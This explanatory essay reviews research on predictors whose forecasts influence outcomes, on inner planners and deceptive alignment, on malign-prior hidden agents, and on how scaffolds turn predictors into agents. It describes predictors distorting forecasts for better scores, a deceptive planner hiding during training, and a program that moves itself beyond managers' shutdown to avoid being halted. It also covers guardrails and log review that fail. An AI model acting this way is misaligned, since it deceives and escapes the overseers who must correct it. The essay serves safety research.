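The only self-consistent forecast is one third, with a penalty of 0.222. But a forecast of 0 has a penalty of only 0.2, the lowest possible, even though the true chance of failure is then 20%. Misreporting adds 0.04 to the penalty, but the lower chance of failure makes the event more predictable, which subtracts 0.062. A sealed forecast would not get this reduction, because it could not affect the chance of failure.

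Whether a predictor ends up at one third or at 0 depends on how the firm trains it. Suppose the firm starts with a forecast of 0, observes how often pumps fail, makes that rate its next forecast, and repeats. The first four forecasts are 0, 0.2, 0.28 and 0.312, and the gap to one third shrinks by 60% each round. Each round, the firm picks the forecast that would have had the best Brier score on the latest outcomes, without considering what would have happened if it had published a different forecast.

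Now suppose the firm starts with a forecast of one third, tests small changes to it in the real world, and keeps any that improve the average score. A forecast of 0.30 has a penalty of 0.218, lower than the 0.222 at one third, so the firm keeps it. Further changes move the forecast down to 0. The scoring rule is the same, but this procedure compares forecasts by the results they bring about.

The two procedures differ by one term in the slope of the penalty. If the outcomes are held fixed, the slope is 2(p − f(p)), which is zero at one third. If the forecast can change the outcomes, the slope also includes f′(p)(1 − 2p), where f′(p) is how fast the chance of failure rises with the forecast, here 0.4. At one third, this term is about 0.133, so lowering the forecast improves the score. Ordinary gradient descent on recorded outcomes omits the term, but trial and error in deployment includes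 it, as does choosing among several deployed predictors by their scores.

The pull can be weak. If the firm used a forecast of one third in one factory and 0 in another, it would need about 1,500 pumps in each before the difference in average score reached two standard errors. But the pull would stay in the same direction for as long as the firm kept selecting this way. A predictor that ended up forecasting 0 would be wrong about pumps, and the procedure would have selected that forecast for its effect on them, which is what distinguishes an agent from a predictor.

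Perdomo and colleagues use a similar example, a biased coin whose bias depends partly on the forecast. With a forecast of 50%, the chance of heads is μ away from 50%, and moving the forecast further in the same direction adds ε times the distance moved. The stable forecast is then μ/(1 − ε) from 50%, and the optimal forecast is μ/(1 − 2ε) from 50%. The pump is the limiting case of this coin, with μ = 0.1 and ε = 0.4. When a forecast shifts the chance of an event toward the forecast value, the optimal forecast is more extreme than the honest one, because exaggerating makes the event more predictable.

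### How far the best-scoring forecast is from the truth

Oesterheld and colleagues show that the gap between honesty and the best score extends beyond the Brier score and a few contrived examples. They consider a forecaster who knows how people will react and maximises the expected score. For every strictly proper scoring rule and every forecast strictly between 0 and 1, they construct a reaction function under which that forecast is the only honest (self-consistent) one, yet another forecast scores better. The construction works even when a change in the forecast always moves the true chance by a smaller amount.

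A second theorem shows that such cases are typical. For a smooth reaction function drawn at random under fairly mild conditions, with probability 1 no self-consistent forecast strictly between 0 and 1 has the best score. At a self-consistent forecast, the first term of the slope above is zero, so the forecast can be optimal only if the second term is zero too. With the Brier score, the forecast must then either be exactly 50% or have no influence at that point, and a random function almost never has a self-consistent forecast that meets either condition.

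This says nothing about the size of the error, which can be small. For a yes-or-no event and the Brier score, the bound in the paper works out as

|p − f(p)| ≤ α × |p − 1/2|,

where p is the score-maximising forecast and α is the largest amount by which the chance of the event can change per unit change in the forecast. Since p is at most 1/2 away from 1/2, the error is never more than α/2. If α is 0.05, the forecast can be off by at most 2.5 percentage points. The pump example has an α of 0.4 and an error of 20 points, exactly the maximum. When α is below 1, a similar bound limits the distance from the self-consistent forecast to α/(2(1 − α)), and the pump reaches that limit as well.

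In the pump example, the best-scoring forecast also happens to make failure as unlikely as any forecast can. Oesterheld and colleagues' bank-run example shows that this is luck. There, the chance of a run after a forecast p is

f(p) = p − 1.5(p − 0.1)(p − 0.6)(p − 0.9),

so forecasts of 10%, 60% and 90% are all self-consistent. The best Brier score comes from none of these, but from announcing that a run is certain. This raises the chance of a run to 94.6% and has an expected penalty of 0.054, compared with 0.09 for an honest forecast of 10%. The Brier score improves when events become more predictable, whether or not anyone wants them to happen.

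The researchers also ran simulations with five possible outcomes. They generated 1,000 random linear reaction functions and calculated the best-scoring forecast for each, although 52 runs did not finish within two minutes. In the remaining 948, the straight-line distance between the best-scoring forecast and the true probabilities averaged 0.100, with a median of 0.076. The best-scoring forecast was an average of 0.152 from the self-consistent forecast. Errors depended on the location of the self-consistent forecast as well as on the strength of influence, and were usually much smaller than the bound.

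These averages come from very influential forecasts, since the reported figures imply that the strength of influence, the equivalent of α, averaged about 0.56. A forecast of whether one pump will fail would rarely have that much effect, though a famous AI's forecast of a bank run might. The simulations show that simple reactions to a forecast can produce large errors, but not how large the errors would be in practice.

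### Changing the score

A different scoring rule can help with yes-or-no questions. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that if a forecast's influence has a known limit, some proper scoring rule makes the best-scoring forecast as accurate as one likes. Such a rule makes the score lost by misreporting large compared with the score gained by making the event more predictable. Rules based on exponential functions do this across the whole range of probabilities.

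They do so by penalizing some errors far more than others. With an α of 0.4 and a permitted error of 0.01 in the paper's measure of distance, a small error near a probability of 2/3 is penalized about 110 times as heavily as the same error near 1/2. Tightening the permitted error to 0.001 raises the ratio to about 3 × 10²⁰. A network trained with such a rule might learn very little about events with a probability near 1/2. The paper proves that every rule with the same accuracy guarantee has this problem.

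Even this repair fails when there are three or more possible outcomes. No proper scoring rule can then guarantee arbitrarily small errors, and the tightest bound a rule can guarantee shrinks only in proportion to the forecast's influence. The firm would face this limit if it asked whether a pump will fail in its first year, fail later or not fail at all. Language models give probabilities for thousands of possible next words, so a repair that works only for two outcomes helps them little.

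Boeken and colleagues prove a further impossibility result for classical scoring rules and propose scoring only the difference between the forecast and the probabilities it leads to. The ordinary Brier penalty also includes the uncertainty of the event, which a forecaster can reduce through influence. Suppose two identical pumps run independently under the same published forecast p, and let y₁ and y₂ be 1 if the respective pump fails and 0 otherwise. The product (p − y₁)(p − y₂) then has an expected value of (p − f(p))². In the maintenance example, this is 0.04 for a forecast of 0 and zero only for the honest forecast of one third.

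Calculating such a score takes more than one outcome, because the expected value of any score based on a single yes-or-no outcome is a straight line when plotted against the true chance, and a straight line cannot be zero at the forecast and positive on both sides of it. The method therefore works much better for pumps, which come in batches, than for the failure of a particular bank. Other proposals change the question to what would follow from each possible action, or make several predictors compete, as in *Joint Scoring Rules* (2024).

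### Learning from outcomes without a reward for influence

The other option is to keep the usual score and choose a training procedure that does not account for the benefits of influence. Oesterheld and colleagues discuss several, including repeated refitting, and show that they lead to forecasts that are self-consistent or close to it. Perdomo and colleagues had already worked out when refitting converges. For a single probability and the Brier score, it converges if α is below 1, as it is for the pump, where α is 0.4. For general models, the data must respond weakly enough to changes in the model, and the penalty must also be smooth and strongly curved. Perdomo and colleagues give counterexamples in which refitting never converges when any one of these conditions fails.

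Finding a stable model can be very hard once influence exceeds the level at which refitting is sure to converge. *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* (2026) proves that the problem is PPAD-hard even slightly above that level. Problems in the class PPAD always have a solution, often because of a fixed-point theorem, but no efficient general method for finding one is known. The difficulty comes from models with many parameters. If the forecast is a single probability p and f is continuous, anyone who can check f(p) can find a self-consistent forecast by repeatedly halving the range.

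Farina and Perdomo avoid both limits by letting the predictor switch at random among several models. Regret is how much worse a series of models scored than the best single model would have scored on the same outcomes, and a no-regret procedure's average regret falls to zero over time. They prove that an even mixture of all the models such a procedure has produced is stable, with an error no larger than the average regret. The theorem makes no assumption about how people react, so it holds even when their reactions change abruptly, as at a cutoff. The mixture is stable because regret compares models on the outcomes that actually happened, so changing those outcomes isn't rewarded.

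The relief valve example illustrates a stable mixture. If the firm refits only on the latest batch, its forecasts alternate between 25% and 5% forever. If it refits on all its records, they settle close to 15%. About half fall just below the cutoff and lead to a 25% chance of failure, while the rest are at or above it and lead to 5%. The forecasts are right on average, since 15% of all pumps fail, but each is about ten points off, and the average penalty is about 0.128. Always publishing exactly 15% would give every pump a valve, which in this case would make the pumps safer as well as cut the penalty to 0.058. But only a procedure that took the effects of its forecasts into account would tend to settle on that forecast.

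Forecasts that stay calibrated after people react to them can still be useless. In *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, Perdomo (2025) proves that forecasters can always efficiently find predictions that match outcomes on average, even within many subgroups, however people react. But these predictions may explain none of the variation in outcomes and have the worst score available. Suppose an event always happens with exactly the probability forecast. A forecast of 50% is then perfectly calibrated and has a squared-error penalty of 0.25, while forecasts of 0% and 100% are also perfectly calibrated and have no penalty. The predictor's influence would not show in its records, which would look just like those of a good predictor that had none.

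Refitting can also favour some outcomes over others without any reward for doing so. In the discussion under John_Maxwell's post, Vanessa Kosoy describes a Bayesian predictor that repeatedly names one of two outcomes, A or B, choosing at random according to its current beliefs. It wrongly assumes that its forecasts have no effect. If it names A, A happens 99% of the time, and if it names B, B always happens. B therefore happens slightly more often than the predictor names it, so its belief in B rises, and Kosoy shows that it ends up naming B practically all the time.

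The drift that Kosoy describes is certain in the long run, but it could be far too slow to matter, depending on how the predictor uses its data. If the predictor refitted from scratch on a large new batch each round, the share of A would halve about every 69 rounds. A Bayesian predictor that keeps all its data changes more and more slowly, and halving the expected share of A would take about 2¹⁰⁰ times as many rounds as it had already completed.

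Farina and Perdomo's guarantees for gradient descent don't cover large neural networks. The guarantees assume that the penalty is convex in the model's parameters (roughly, shaped like a single bowl), but a neural network's penalty has a much more complicated shape. Their main theorem would still apply to a network whose regret turned out to be low, but nobody can guarantee in advance that its regret will be low.

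## The case that a capable predictor starts to plan even without such rewards

When a predictor learns only from a fixed archive, its outputs can't change the records that determine its score, so training doesn't reward influence. The LessWrong essay that disagrees with Bengio and colleagues accepts this but argues that a capable enough predictor may start planning toward outcomes anyway.

The author reaches this conclusion by proposing safeguards and looking for ways around them. A system that maximises its accuracy at predicting a camera's images could seize the camera and feed it a blank image forever. Asking what the camera would show if the system gave no answer removes that incentive, but the system might still affect the world in other ways, such as exploiting faults in the computer that runs it. The next safeguard is to train on past data and let nobody act on the outputs until training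 is over. The author objects to this too, and offers no fix.

### From generality to planning

The objection is a chain of five inferences, some much better supported than others.

1. Hard and varied prediction tasks select for general problem-solving. Whether a pump fails can depend on its alloy, the maintenance budget and the habits of the night crew, and a network that can reason about all of them will tend to beat one with a separate rule of thumb for each. This is an empirical claim, and the range of things language models can now do supports it.
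2. A general problem-solver has to choose what to compute, including which inputs to examine and when to stop. This is close to deductive, since no finite system can work through everything that might be relevant.
3. Training makes these choices serve accuracy. This is empirical, and it should hold to the extent that gradient descent succeeds in lowering the penalty.
4. The predictor will understand that its outputs have effects once people use it. This is also empirical. A system that knows a lot about the world will know that people act on forecasts, but it might not apply that knowledge to itself.
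5. When new ways of raising accuracy become available, such as misleading an engineer or taking over more computers, the predictor will use those too. This is a conjecture. The author says that it doesn't follow by necessity and offers it only as a default assumption.

Some researchers who are fairly optimistic about predictors support the second step. In *Conditioning Predictive Models*, Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues (2023) point out that a system forecasting tomorrow's posts on an internet forum can't model the entire world, so it has to focus on what matters for the posts. They conclude that any competent predictor will probably contain some kind of inner optimizer, which is a process inside the trained model that searches for ways to achieve an aim of its own. Here the aim would be to use the model's limited computation well.

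They also warn that a model good at managing its internal resources might come to treat the rest of the world as another resource, and start rearranging the world to help it predict. They think a model can have the right boundary between itself and everything else, but that it would be very hard to tell from its behaviour whether it does. They hope the right boundary is the more natural one for a network to learn, or that researchers can check it by examining the network's internals.

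The fifth step is the weakest. A network can learn to examine a pump's seal before its paint just from experience of which calculations helped. Misleading an engineer might also improve accuracy, but it requires a model of the engineer and of how the output will reach them, as well as an aim that extends beyond the calculation in progress. Training on a fixed archive gives the network practice at choosing calculations on every question, but never rewards it for misleading an engineer. The essay's conclusion therefore depends on how a habit learned in one setting extends to a very different one, which the training penalty does not determine.

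### Whether training removes a half-formed planner

A commenter on the essay replied that gradient descent would remove such a planner before it became dangerous. If part of the network starts to give slightly worse forecasts now to make later ones easier, training on a fixed archive weakens that part. The worse forecasts raise the penalty, and the later ones get no easier because the records are the same whatever the network does.

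The size of this correction depends on how often the planner distorts its forecasts during training. Suppose a half-formed planner mistakes 1% of training cases for real use and moves its forecasts in those cases ten percentage points away from the honest ones. Under the Brier score, each distorted forecast adds 0.01 to the penalty on average, so the average penalty over all cases rises by 0.0001. That is a weak signal, but training repeats it over many cases and gives no signal in the opposite direction.

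The essay's reply is that a planner might never reveal itself. It would predict honestly while it is too weak to do anything better, and once it is clever enough to understand its situation, it would keep predicting honestly until it could succeed at something else. If the share of mistaken cases falls from 1% to zero, the extra penalty disappears, and training on accuracy can't distinguish this network from a harmless one.

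The commenter had two responses. The first was that many strange networks would also have perfect training records, such as one that predicts well in training but crashes as soon as people use it, or one that switches to displaying a picture of a paperclip. A perfect record is no reason to expect any of them in particular. The second was that gradient descent improves networks that partly work. Before there is a planner that always recognises training, there should be one that sometimes gets this wrong, and it would be easier for that one to learn to stop planning than to learn to hide it.

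This seems right about planners that serve no purpose during training. Code that crashes a network after training does no useful work, so there is no reason for it to appear. But the essay's planner allocates the computation that makes the forecasts accurate, so training would keep it. It is uncertain whether something that is good at allocating computation also has an aim general enough to extend to engineers and power supplies.

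### What an inner planner would know

*Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, by Cohen and Hutter, makes the most detailed case against hidden planners. Its basic argument concerns systems trained to imitate people. No human has ever gained total control over humanity, so a system that did so would be a very poor imitation of one. This argument doesn't apply to a pump predictor, which imitates nobody. However, the paper also rebuts six arguments for the opposite conclusion, and several of these rebuttals apply to predictors in general.

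One of the six, which Cohen and Hutter attribute to a 2008 post by Eliezer Yudkowsky, is close to the essay's argument. The argument is that good prediction requires choosing what to think about, that these choices aim at accuracy, and that nearly any aim is easier to achieve with complete control over humanity. Cohen and Hutter note that the last claim is most plausible for long-term aims, but getting one forecast right is a short-term aim. Their main reply is about what the planner would believe about its own choices.

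A planner might have either of two models of what its choices affect. In the narrow model, they affect only the current calculation, and nothing after it ends matters. In the wide model, they also change the state of a computer on Earth, and through it the outside world. Both models fit the planner's whole experience equally well, because none of its choices has ever had a visible effect outside the calculation. The wide model is more complicated, so a planner that prefers simple explanations will use the narrow one. It will then have no reason to look for hardware faults, and engineers build hardware so that such faults rarely show up by accident.

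Cohen and Hutter argue that the wide model would need something extra, even though a good predictor already has a great deal of information about Earth, including its computers. That information includes what the planner actually does, but a planner has to compare possible actions, most of which it won't take. For that, the model needs an additional rule for inserting each possible action into a particular computer and working out the results, and facts about physics don't include that rule.

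The reply is weaker for a predictor used as a gatekeeper. When a predictor imitates a person, nothing that happens after the forecast affects whether it was right. But engineers who read a five-year forecast about a pump can affect whether the pump fails. The Scientist AI would also learn to estimate what happens if the scaffold releases a particular number, so it would already have part of the wide model. That part doesn't cover the planner's choices about what to compute, so some of the extra complexity remains.

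Cohen and Hutter also address deceptive alignment, in which a planner with some other goal predicts well during training so that training leaves it unchanged. Such a network needs one part that works out the right forecast and another, the planner, that decides whether to pass it on. During training, the planner always passes it on. A part that simply approved every forecast would do equally well, so they expect training to replace the planner with something simpler or to put its parameters to better use, for example in spotting exceptions. The planner can't prevent this because it has only one acceptable choice on each question, while each update adjusts many parameters.

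The planner and the forecasting part might share the same parameters. They compare this case to a network that learns to identify the subject of a picture and the artist of a recording. If training continues with pictures alone, the network's ability to recognise artists fades. They expect a shared planner to fade similarly, but they say the argument isn't conclusive because it depends on the network's design. The argument is also weaker if the planner allocates computation, because a part that always outputs "yes" could not replace it.

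Another of the six arguments starts from the fact that people plan. To forecast how a manufacturer will respond to a failed audit, a predictor may have to work out the manufacturer's plan, so it must be able to plan. Cohen and Hutter answer that such a plan is only an intermediate result, and nothing in the network carries it out. Hubinger and colleagues worry that once a network can plan over the long term to predict others, gradient descent might repurpose that ability to choose the network's own outputs. They think this is especially likely if developers go on to train the network with rewards. The two views are compatible, because Hubinger and colleagues are describing what further training could do to a network like the one Cohen and Hutter describe.

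### How simple the aim of prediction is

A common argument for expecting deceptive alignment is that deceptive networks may be simpler than honest ones. A network that has really learned to satisfy human preferences must contain a specification of those preferences, or at least a way to find them in its knowledge of the world. A deceptive network needs only a simple long-term goal, because it can work out what its trainers want when necessary.

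Hubinger and colleagues argue that this advantage shrinks or disappears when the task is prediction. Both kinds of network need a good model of the world to score well, and once a network has one, specifying the aim of giving the most likely observation takes very little more. They therefore think keeping a predictor honest is the easiest problem of its kind that they know of, among approaches that might be both safe and competitive.

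They give two further reasons for optimism and qualify both. First, a predictor rarely needs to know how it fits into the world to predict the next word, so it may go a long time without the self-knowledge that deception requires. Eventually, though, that knowledge would slightly improve its predictions, for instance about how developers collect their data. Second, the training objective scores only the current prediction, so training would have to add a long-term goal separately. But the predictor has to model people who do have long-term goals.

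A predictor has to represent where its data come from, which Hubinger and colleagues call its camera. For a language model, the camera is everything between events in the world and the text in the training set, including how people write, publish and collect it. Many different cameras fit the same training data but lead to different predictions in new cases. A deceptive network could avoid specifying a camera by working out in each case which answer would gain it the most power. It would still need a way to measure progress toward its own goal, so whether it is simpler than an honest predictor depends on whether that measure is less complex than the camera. Hubinger and colleagues suggest making data collection as straightforward as possible, so that the camera an honest predictor needs is easy to specify.

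Even a predictor with the right aim could cause trouble if it solved a hard problem by searching through possible programs and running the one that works best, because that program might have goals. Hubinger and colleagues observe that an agent with good values would try to avoid running such a program, but a pure predictor has no reason to. They suggest having the predictor reason in explicit steps that people can inspect, so that it never needs the ability to run such a search within a single step.

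### Hypotheses that contain other agents

A predictor's answers can also serve a goal that the predictor doesn't have. In the comment with the example of outcomes A and B, Vanessa Kosoy describes a second problem for Bayesian predictors, which give more weight to hypotheses that have predicted well. Some hypotheses might contain an intelligent agent. The agent could predict correctly for a long time, so that its hypothesis gains weight, and then give one answer chosen for its effect on the world.

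Suppose the pump firm's predictor compares the wear hypothesis, that pumps fail through ordinary wear, with the agent hypothesis, that some agent controls what the records contain. The agent hypothesis starts with odds of one to a million. What happened in each of the archive's 200 records had a probability of 0.8 under the wear hypothesis and 0.9 under the agent hypothesis. Each record therefore multiplies the agent hypothesis's odds by 0.9/0.8, or 1.125. Its odds reach even after about 117 records and are about 17,000 to one in its favor after all 200.

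The firm now asks about a new type of pump. The wear hypothesis, which is correct about this type, gives a 60% chance of failure. The agent hypothesis, which has been accurate until now, gives 1%. The combined forecast is 1.0%, well below the firm's 15% threshold, so the firm builds the pump. If the pump fails, the odds of the agent hypothesis against the wear hypothesis fall by a factor of 60 (0.6/0.01). One bad forecast is not enough to discredit the agent hypothesis, as the table shows for a firm that keeps asking about the same type of pump.

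| Failures of this type so far | Odds in favour of the agent hypothesis | Combined forecast of failure | Firm's decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 17,000 to 1 | 1.0% | Build |
| 1 | 283 to 1 | 1.2% | Build |
| 2 | 4.7 to 1 | 11.3% | Build |
| 3 | 0.08 to 1 | 55.7% | Reject |

Three bad pumps get through before the forecasts recover. A predictor that stops learning after training would do worse, because it would keep forecasting 1% until the firm trained a successor. Kosoy adds that if the departing forecast is self-fulfilling, the agent hypothesis gains weight instead of losing it.

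The example leaves out a third hypothesis, which matches the agent hypothesis on all 200 records but contains no agent, and so gives 60% for the new type. Suppose it starts at a probability of one in a thousand, a thousand times that of the agent hypothesis, because it is simpler. Both hypotheses give every record the same probability, so the data never change this ratio. The combined forecast is then 59.9%, and the firm rejects the pump. The problem therefore arises only if a hypothesis with an agent starts out at least roughly as probable as every equally accurate hypothesis without one.

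Paul Christiano argued in 2016 that an idealised predictor using the universal prior, also called the Solomonoff prior, might start to plan even without such rewards. This predictor considers every computer program that could have produced its data and halves a program's starting weight for each extra bit of length, so a program 20 bits longer gets about a millionth of the weight. Mark Xu's *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign* (2020) summarises the argument. Very short programs can simulate whole universes, much as the Game of Life produces rich patterns from a few rules. Some of these universes may contain intelligent beings who want to influence whoever is using the prior.

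Cohen and Hutter describe how the beings might do this. The beings broadcast the kind of data that might come from a world where predictions matter, and some of it happens to match ours. Their program then counts as an explanation of our data. Later, the beings broadcast a well-timed mistake, which the predictor repeats.

Their objection is essentially the third hypothesis above. The beings have to choose which worlds to copy, so their program must contain a way to identify important worlds that are open to manipulation. A program that picked from the same set directly, without the beings, would produce the same data and should be shorter. The beings also have to specify where in our world the data come from, which takes as much information as it would in an ordinary explanation. Cohen and Hutter add that Christiano considers the argument possibly but not likely correct for the advanced systems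 that people will end up building.

Others dispute the set-up. The post *am i confused about the malign universal prior argument* points out that no program can compute the universal prior, so beings inside a program can't, strictly speaking, use it themselves or simulate anyone who does. Cole Wyeth (2025), in *Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument*, describes a different doubt. If sound reasoning leads to the conclusion that we may be in a simulation whose owners will interfere, we should believe it too, and the predictor is not under attack. Wyeth has since moved somewhat toward Christiano's view. Real networks don't weigh programs by length, so this dispute applies to them only loosely, but it raises the question of whether a network's training favours explanations with a hidden agent over equally accurate explanations without one.

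Hubinger and colleagues suggest that the simplest camera may be one that covers every process that could be producing the data, including simulations. A predictor with such a camera could conclude that it is probably inside a simulation, and whoever runs the simulation would then influence its answers. To avoid this, they want predictors to learn a fixed, physical camera, such as one that covers the contents of certain websites between certain dates.

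They also describe a version of the problem that needs no simulations. In 1990, an exceptionally strong game of chess most likely came from an exceptional human player, but by 2022 it almost certainly came from a computer. Similarly, suppose someone asks a predictor to continue a document, dated next year, that contains a complete solution to AI safety. Because people are unlikely to find one so soon, the predictor may predict that the more likely author is a deceptive AI trying to manipulate its readers, and then write what such an AI would write. It would do this without having a goal or making a mistake. It wouldn't need to be as capable as the AI it imitates, since even a rough guess at a manipulative text could do harm.

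Cohen and Hutter give a related reason to worry less about systems that imitate people. If a system imitates a human author writing a story in which an AI takes over the world, the story won't contain a plan that works, because the author doesn't have one. This is less reassuring for systems asked to do work that no person could do, so Hubinger and colleagues recommend asking predictors only for what people might write. A predictor that returns only a probability gives another agent less room for manipulation than one that writes documents, but as the pump example shows, a single number can be enough when a decision depends on whether it crosses a threshold.

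### What the sparsity argument covers

Bengio and colleagues argue that an inner planner, like a hypothesis with a hidden agent, would have to produce coordinated errors, which they expect to be rare. This argument doesn't require anyone to find the planner or know its goals. They add that people could notice a planner that showed up in the predictor's stated explanations.

This argument assumes that training could favour dangerous predictors only if danger were accidentally linked to something training rewards. The LessWrong essay challenges that assumption by proposing a link that is not accidental. If training rewards general problem-solving, and general problem-solvers tend to extend their planning to the world, then training for capability also selects for danger. Whether it does is an empirical question that the theorem leaves open and that experiments on trained models can only partly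 answer.

An inner planner would be another single flaw that produces many errors at once. The sparsity argument concerns harms that take many errors or very large ones, but Kosoy's agent needs only one well-chosen answer, if that answer's effects are irreversible. Although lowering one forecast from 60% to 1% is a large error, nothing shows that predictors with one such error are rare.

If a trained network gives a hypothesis with a hidden agent more weight than the evidence supports, it deviates from the Bayesian posterior, and the sparsity argument applies. If the posterior itself gives the hypothesis a lot of weight, a network that does the same is representing the posterior accurately. For that case, Bengio and colleagues rely on a separate assumption, that a gatekeeper using the exact posterior would be safe over the whole period of use.

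They offer some reasons to believe it. A broad prior should give little weight to elaborate harmful mechanisms. If a malicious agent came to dominate the posterior, people could discover this by asking the predictor to explain its data. They also expect this to make the system more cautious, since a predictor that assigns high probability to a malicious agent should forecast the harm the agent will do, and the gatekeeper would then block more.

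That last reason holds for an agent the predictor describes as acting in our world, such as a supplier who falsifies test results. It fails for the agent in the pump example, whose hypothesis gives the dangerous pump a 1% chance of failure. A gatekeeper that relied on that hypothesis would not block the pump. The third hypothesis, which fits the same records without an agent, protects the firm in that case. Bengio and colleagues require the predictor to consider the correct explanation, but this does not guarantee that the correct explanation starts with more weight than a rival that agrees with it on every record in the archive.

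## The case that the agent is the predictor together with those who act on it

The LessWrong essay is about whether there is a planner inside the predictor. Another objection, which applies even if there is none, is that "non-agentic" describes only the predictor, while what happens in the world depends on the whole system, including those who act on the predictions.

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), an earlier paper on the Scientist AI by Bengio and others, contrasts a chess engine, which prefers winning, with a classifier, which only sorts things into categories. Critics of the Scientist AI reply that you could train a classifier to sort chess moves by quality. If you then always play the move it rates highest, you have a chess player, although the network hasn't changed.

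Some people go too far by arguing that any oracle becomes as much an agent as anything else once someone acts on its answers. An agent would change its outputs if people responded to them differently, but the classifier gives each move the same rating whether you play the highest-rated move, the lowest-rated one or neither. If you always played the lowest-rated move, the same network would be part of a system that plays to lose. The aim therefore comes mostly from the rule for picking moves, although the ratings contain the knowledge of what helps to win.

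### From answers to plans

The same method works for goals outside chess. Suppose the pump firm wants fewer warranty claims and runs this program:

```
goal = "warranty claims fall by half within a year"

repeat until someone stops the program:
    actions = list of things the firm could do next
    for each action in actions:
        score[action] = predictor("If the firm does this next,
                                   will it achieve the goal?")
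    do the action with the highest score
```

The predictor only estimates probabilities, and the rest of the program knows nothing about pumps. Together they make a planner.

In a passage quoted in Gwern's essay *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, Holden Karnofsky distinguishes tools from agents by their last step. Both calculate which action would most increase some quantity, but a tool shows the user the result, while an agent carries out the action. By this definition, a planner becomes a tool if it displays its plan instead of executing it, though how much safer that makes it depends on how carefully someone checks the plan. Karnofsky's example of a tool is Google Maps, which scores routes and displays the best one without trying to trick anybody. Gwern replies that countless drivers follow those routes and so change the traffic, which can make driving in an area worse for everyone.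 No part of that system aims at congestion, so the software and the drivers together can have large effects without being much of an agent.

Querying the predictor about one action at a time, rather than about whole plans, saves a lot of work. With ten options at each of twelve steps, there are a trillion possible plans, but the program makes only 120 queries. This is possible because each query specifies only the next action, and the predictor has to forecast what the firm will do after that. Since the firm will keep following the program, the predictor has to forecast its own later answers.

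Suppose a cautious design has a 30% chance of achieving the goal. A bolder design achieves it if the firm picks the right one of two options at each of two later steps, and fails otherwise. If the predictor models the firm as picking at random, as it did in the past, it gives the bolder design a 25% chance, and the program chooses the cautious one. If the predictor has learned that the program will make those later choices, it gives the bolder design a 100% chance, and the program chooses that one. The system plans better in the second case because the predictor is more accurate about the system it belongs to, even though the predictor has not acquired a goal.

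*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) studies idealised agents that each use a single model to predict both what they will observe and what they will do. In the simplest version, the agent adds up the rewards the model predicts for each possible action, assuming the agent then behaves as the model expects, and takes the action with the highest total. Once the model has learned that the agent chooses this way, its predictions of the agent's later behaviour already include some planning, and choosing the best action adds more. An agent that looks k steps ahead comes to plan as if it looked 2k steps ahead, and so on. Under some additional assumptions, these agents converge to planning over an unlimited horizon. The model only makes predictions, and the goal enters only through the rewards that the agent adds up.

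How well such a system plans also depends on how it queries its predictor. Suppose half of the firm's pumps are suspect, and an extra inspection halves the chance of failure, from 40% to 20% for suspect pumps and from 5% to 2.5% for sound ones. In the past, engineers inspected 90% of the suspect pumps but only 10% of the sound ones, so about 18% of inspected pumps failed, compared with 8.5% of the others. If the program queries how likely a pump is to fail given that someone inspects it, inspection looks harmful. The program should instead query how an inspection would change the chance of failure. Bengio and colleagues require their predictor to learn to answer questions of that kind. Meulemans and colleagues use ordinary conditional probabilities, partly because current foundation models estimate those and do not easily allow for interventions. A program built around such a model may therefore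 pursue its goal actively but choose poor actions.

### Why people would build the loop

Despite its title, Gwern's essay is mainly about incentives. Its economic argument is that people want results more than advice, just as they would rather reach their destination than get good directions to it. People are also slow. If the pump firm spends one day designing a pump and nine days reviewing the design, a program that designs instantly shortens the cycle only from ten days to nine, while dropping the review instead shortens it to one. The essay's own example is high-frequency trading, where if a human overseer accounts for half of the delay in each decision, no improvement to the trading program can more than double the speed of decisions.

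Human review may also stop adding much. In chess contests that pair people with programs, the people at first chose most of the moves. According to Gwern, from around 2007 teams increasingly won because the humans on the opposing team made mistakes, including clicking on the wrong square.

The essay's other argument is that acting makes a system better at learning. An agent can choose which data to study, how long to think about a question and which experiments to run. Gwern adds that an agent can always choose not to act, so the best agent should do at least as well as the best tool, provided it has enough data to learn when acting doesn't help. This argument compares the best possible systems, so it doesn't settle which kind would be more capable on a fixed budget. Training on static data is arguably still the most efficient way to turn computing power into knowledge. If so, a large predictor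 would do most of the reasoning even inside an agent.

Current practice partly fits both views. Meulemans and colleagues describe the main approach to building agents from language models as training a large predictive model and then using it as the starting point for reinforcement learning. The agent gets much of its knowledge from the predictive training, but developers then adjust the predictor according to the rewards it receives. This breaks the central rule of the Scientist AI, whereas the program described above leaves the predictor unchanged.

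The predictor's advice might add to the pressure to turn it into an agent. *Tools want to become agents* argues that the best plan for a goal makes good use of all resources, including the AI itself. Suppose the firm's list of actions includes letting the program approve designs without review. An accurate predictor may give that option the highest score because it would work. Both arguments give reasons to expect that people who have a good predictor will be tempted to build an agent out of it, even if the predictor doesn't want anything.

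### Agency in readable code

Bengio and colleagues accept that the whole system may be an agent. They want any agency to be in the scaffold, where people can inspect it, and not hidden in a network's weights. They require every choice outside the predictor to follow explicit, audited criteria, such as accuracy on fixed data, a fixed set of tests and the predictor's own estimates of harm.

This is an advantage in the chess example, because anyone can read the one word in the code, "highest" or "lowest", that determines whether the system plays to win or to lose. If a single network chose the moves, we would have to interpret millions of numbers to find out its aim. The firm's program can also log every action it considers, along with its score, which a planner inside a network does not do. Nothing in the predictor depends on whether the program keeps running.

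The program as a whole may still behave as if it wanted to keep running. Suppose managers might halt it before the year is over. The best ordinary action has an 80% chance of achieving the goal. A variant that also moves the program to a server the managers can't switch off has an 88% chance, because an interruption is less likely, so the program picks the variant. The predictor has answered honestly, and no line of the code mentions staying in operation. An auditor can find the program's goal by reading the code, but not the means it will use, because those come from the predictor's model of the world. Such self-preservation is one of the main reasons Bengio and colleagues give for avoiding goal-directed systems.

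Their guardrail is supposed to prevent such choices. If its list of harms includes escape from human oversight, the guardrail should block the move to the new server. This protection depends on how complete the list is and how accurately the predictor estimates each harm. A program that searches many actions for a high score will also tend to find the ones whose harm the predictor underestimates.

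It may also be hard to keep all the agency in readable code, because someone or something has to write the list of actions, and writing a good list for a difficult goal takes a lot of ingenuity. Bengio and colleagues allow the scaffold to consult an untrusted agentic model alongside the guardrail. If that model proposes the actions, an auditor can see that the scaffold calls it but not what goals shape its proposals. The logs may also be too long to read. If the program makes a million queries a day, reading one day's log at ten seconds per query would take about 2,800 hours.

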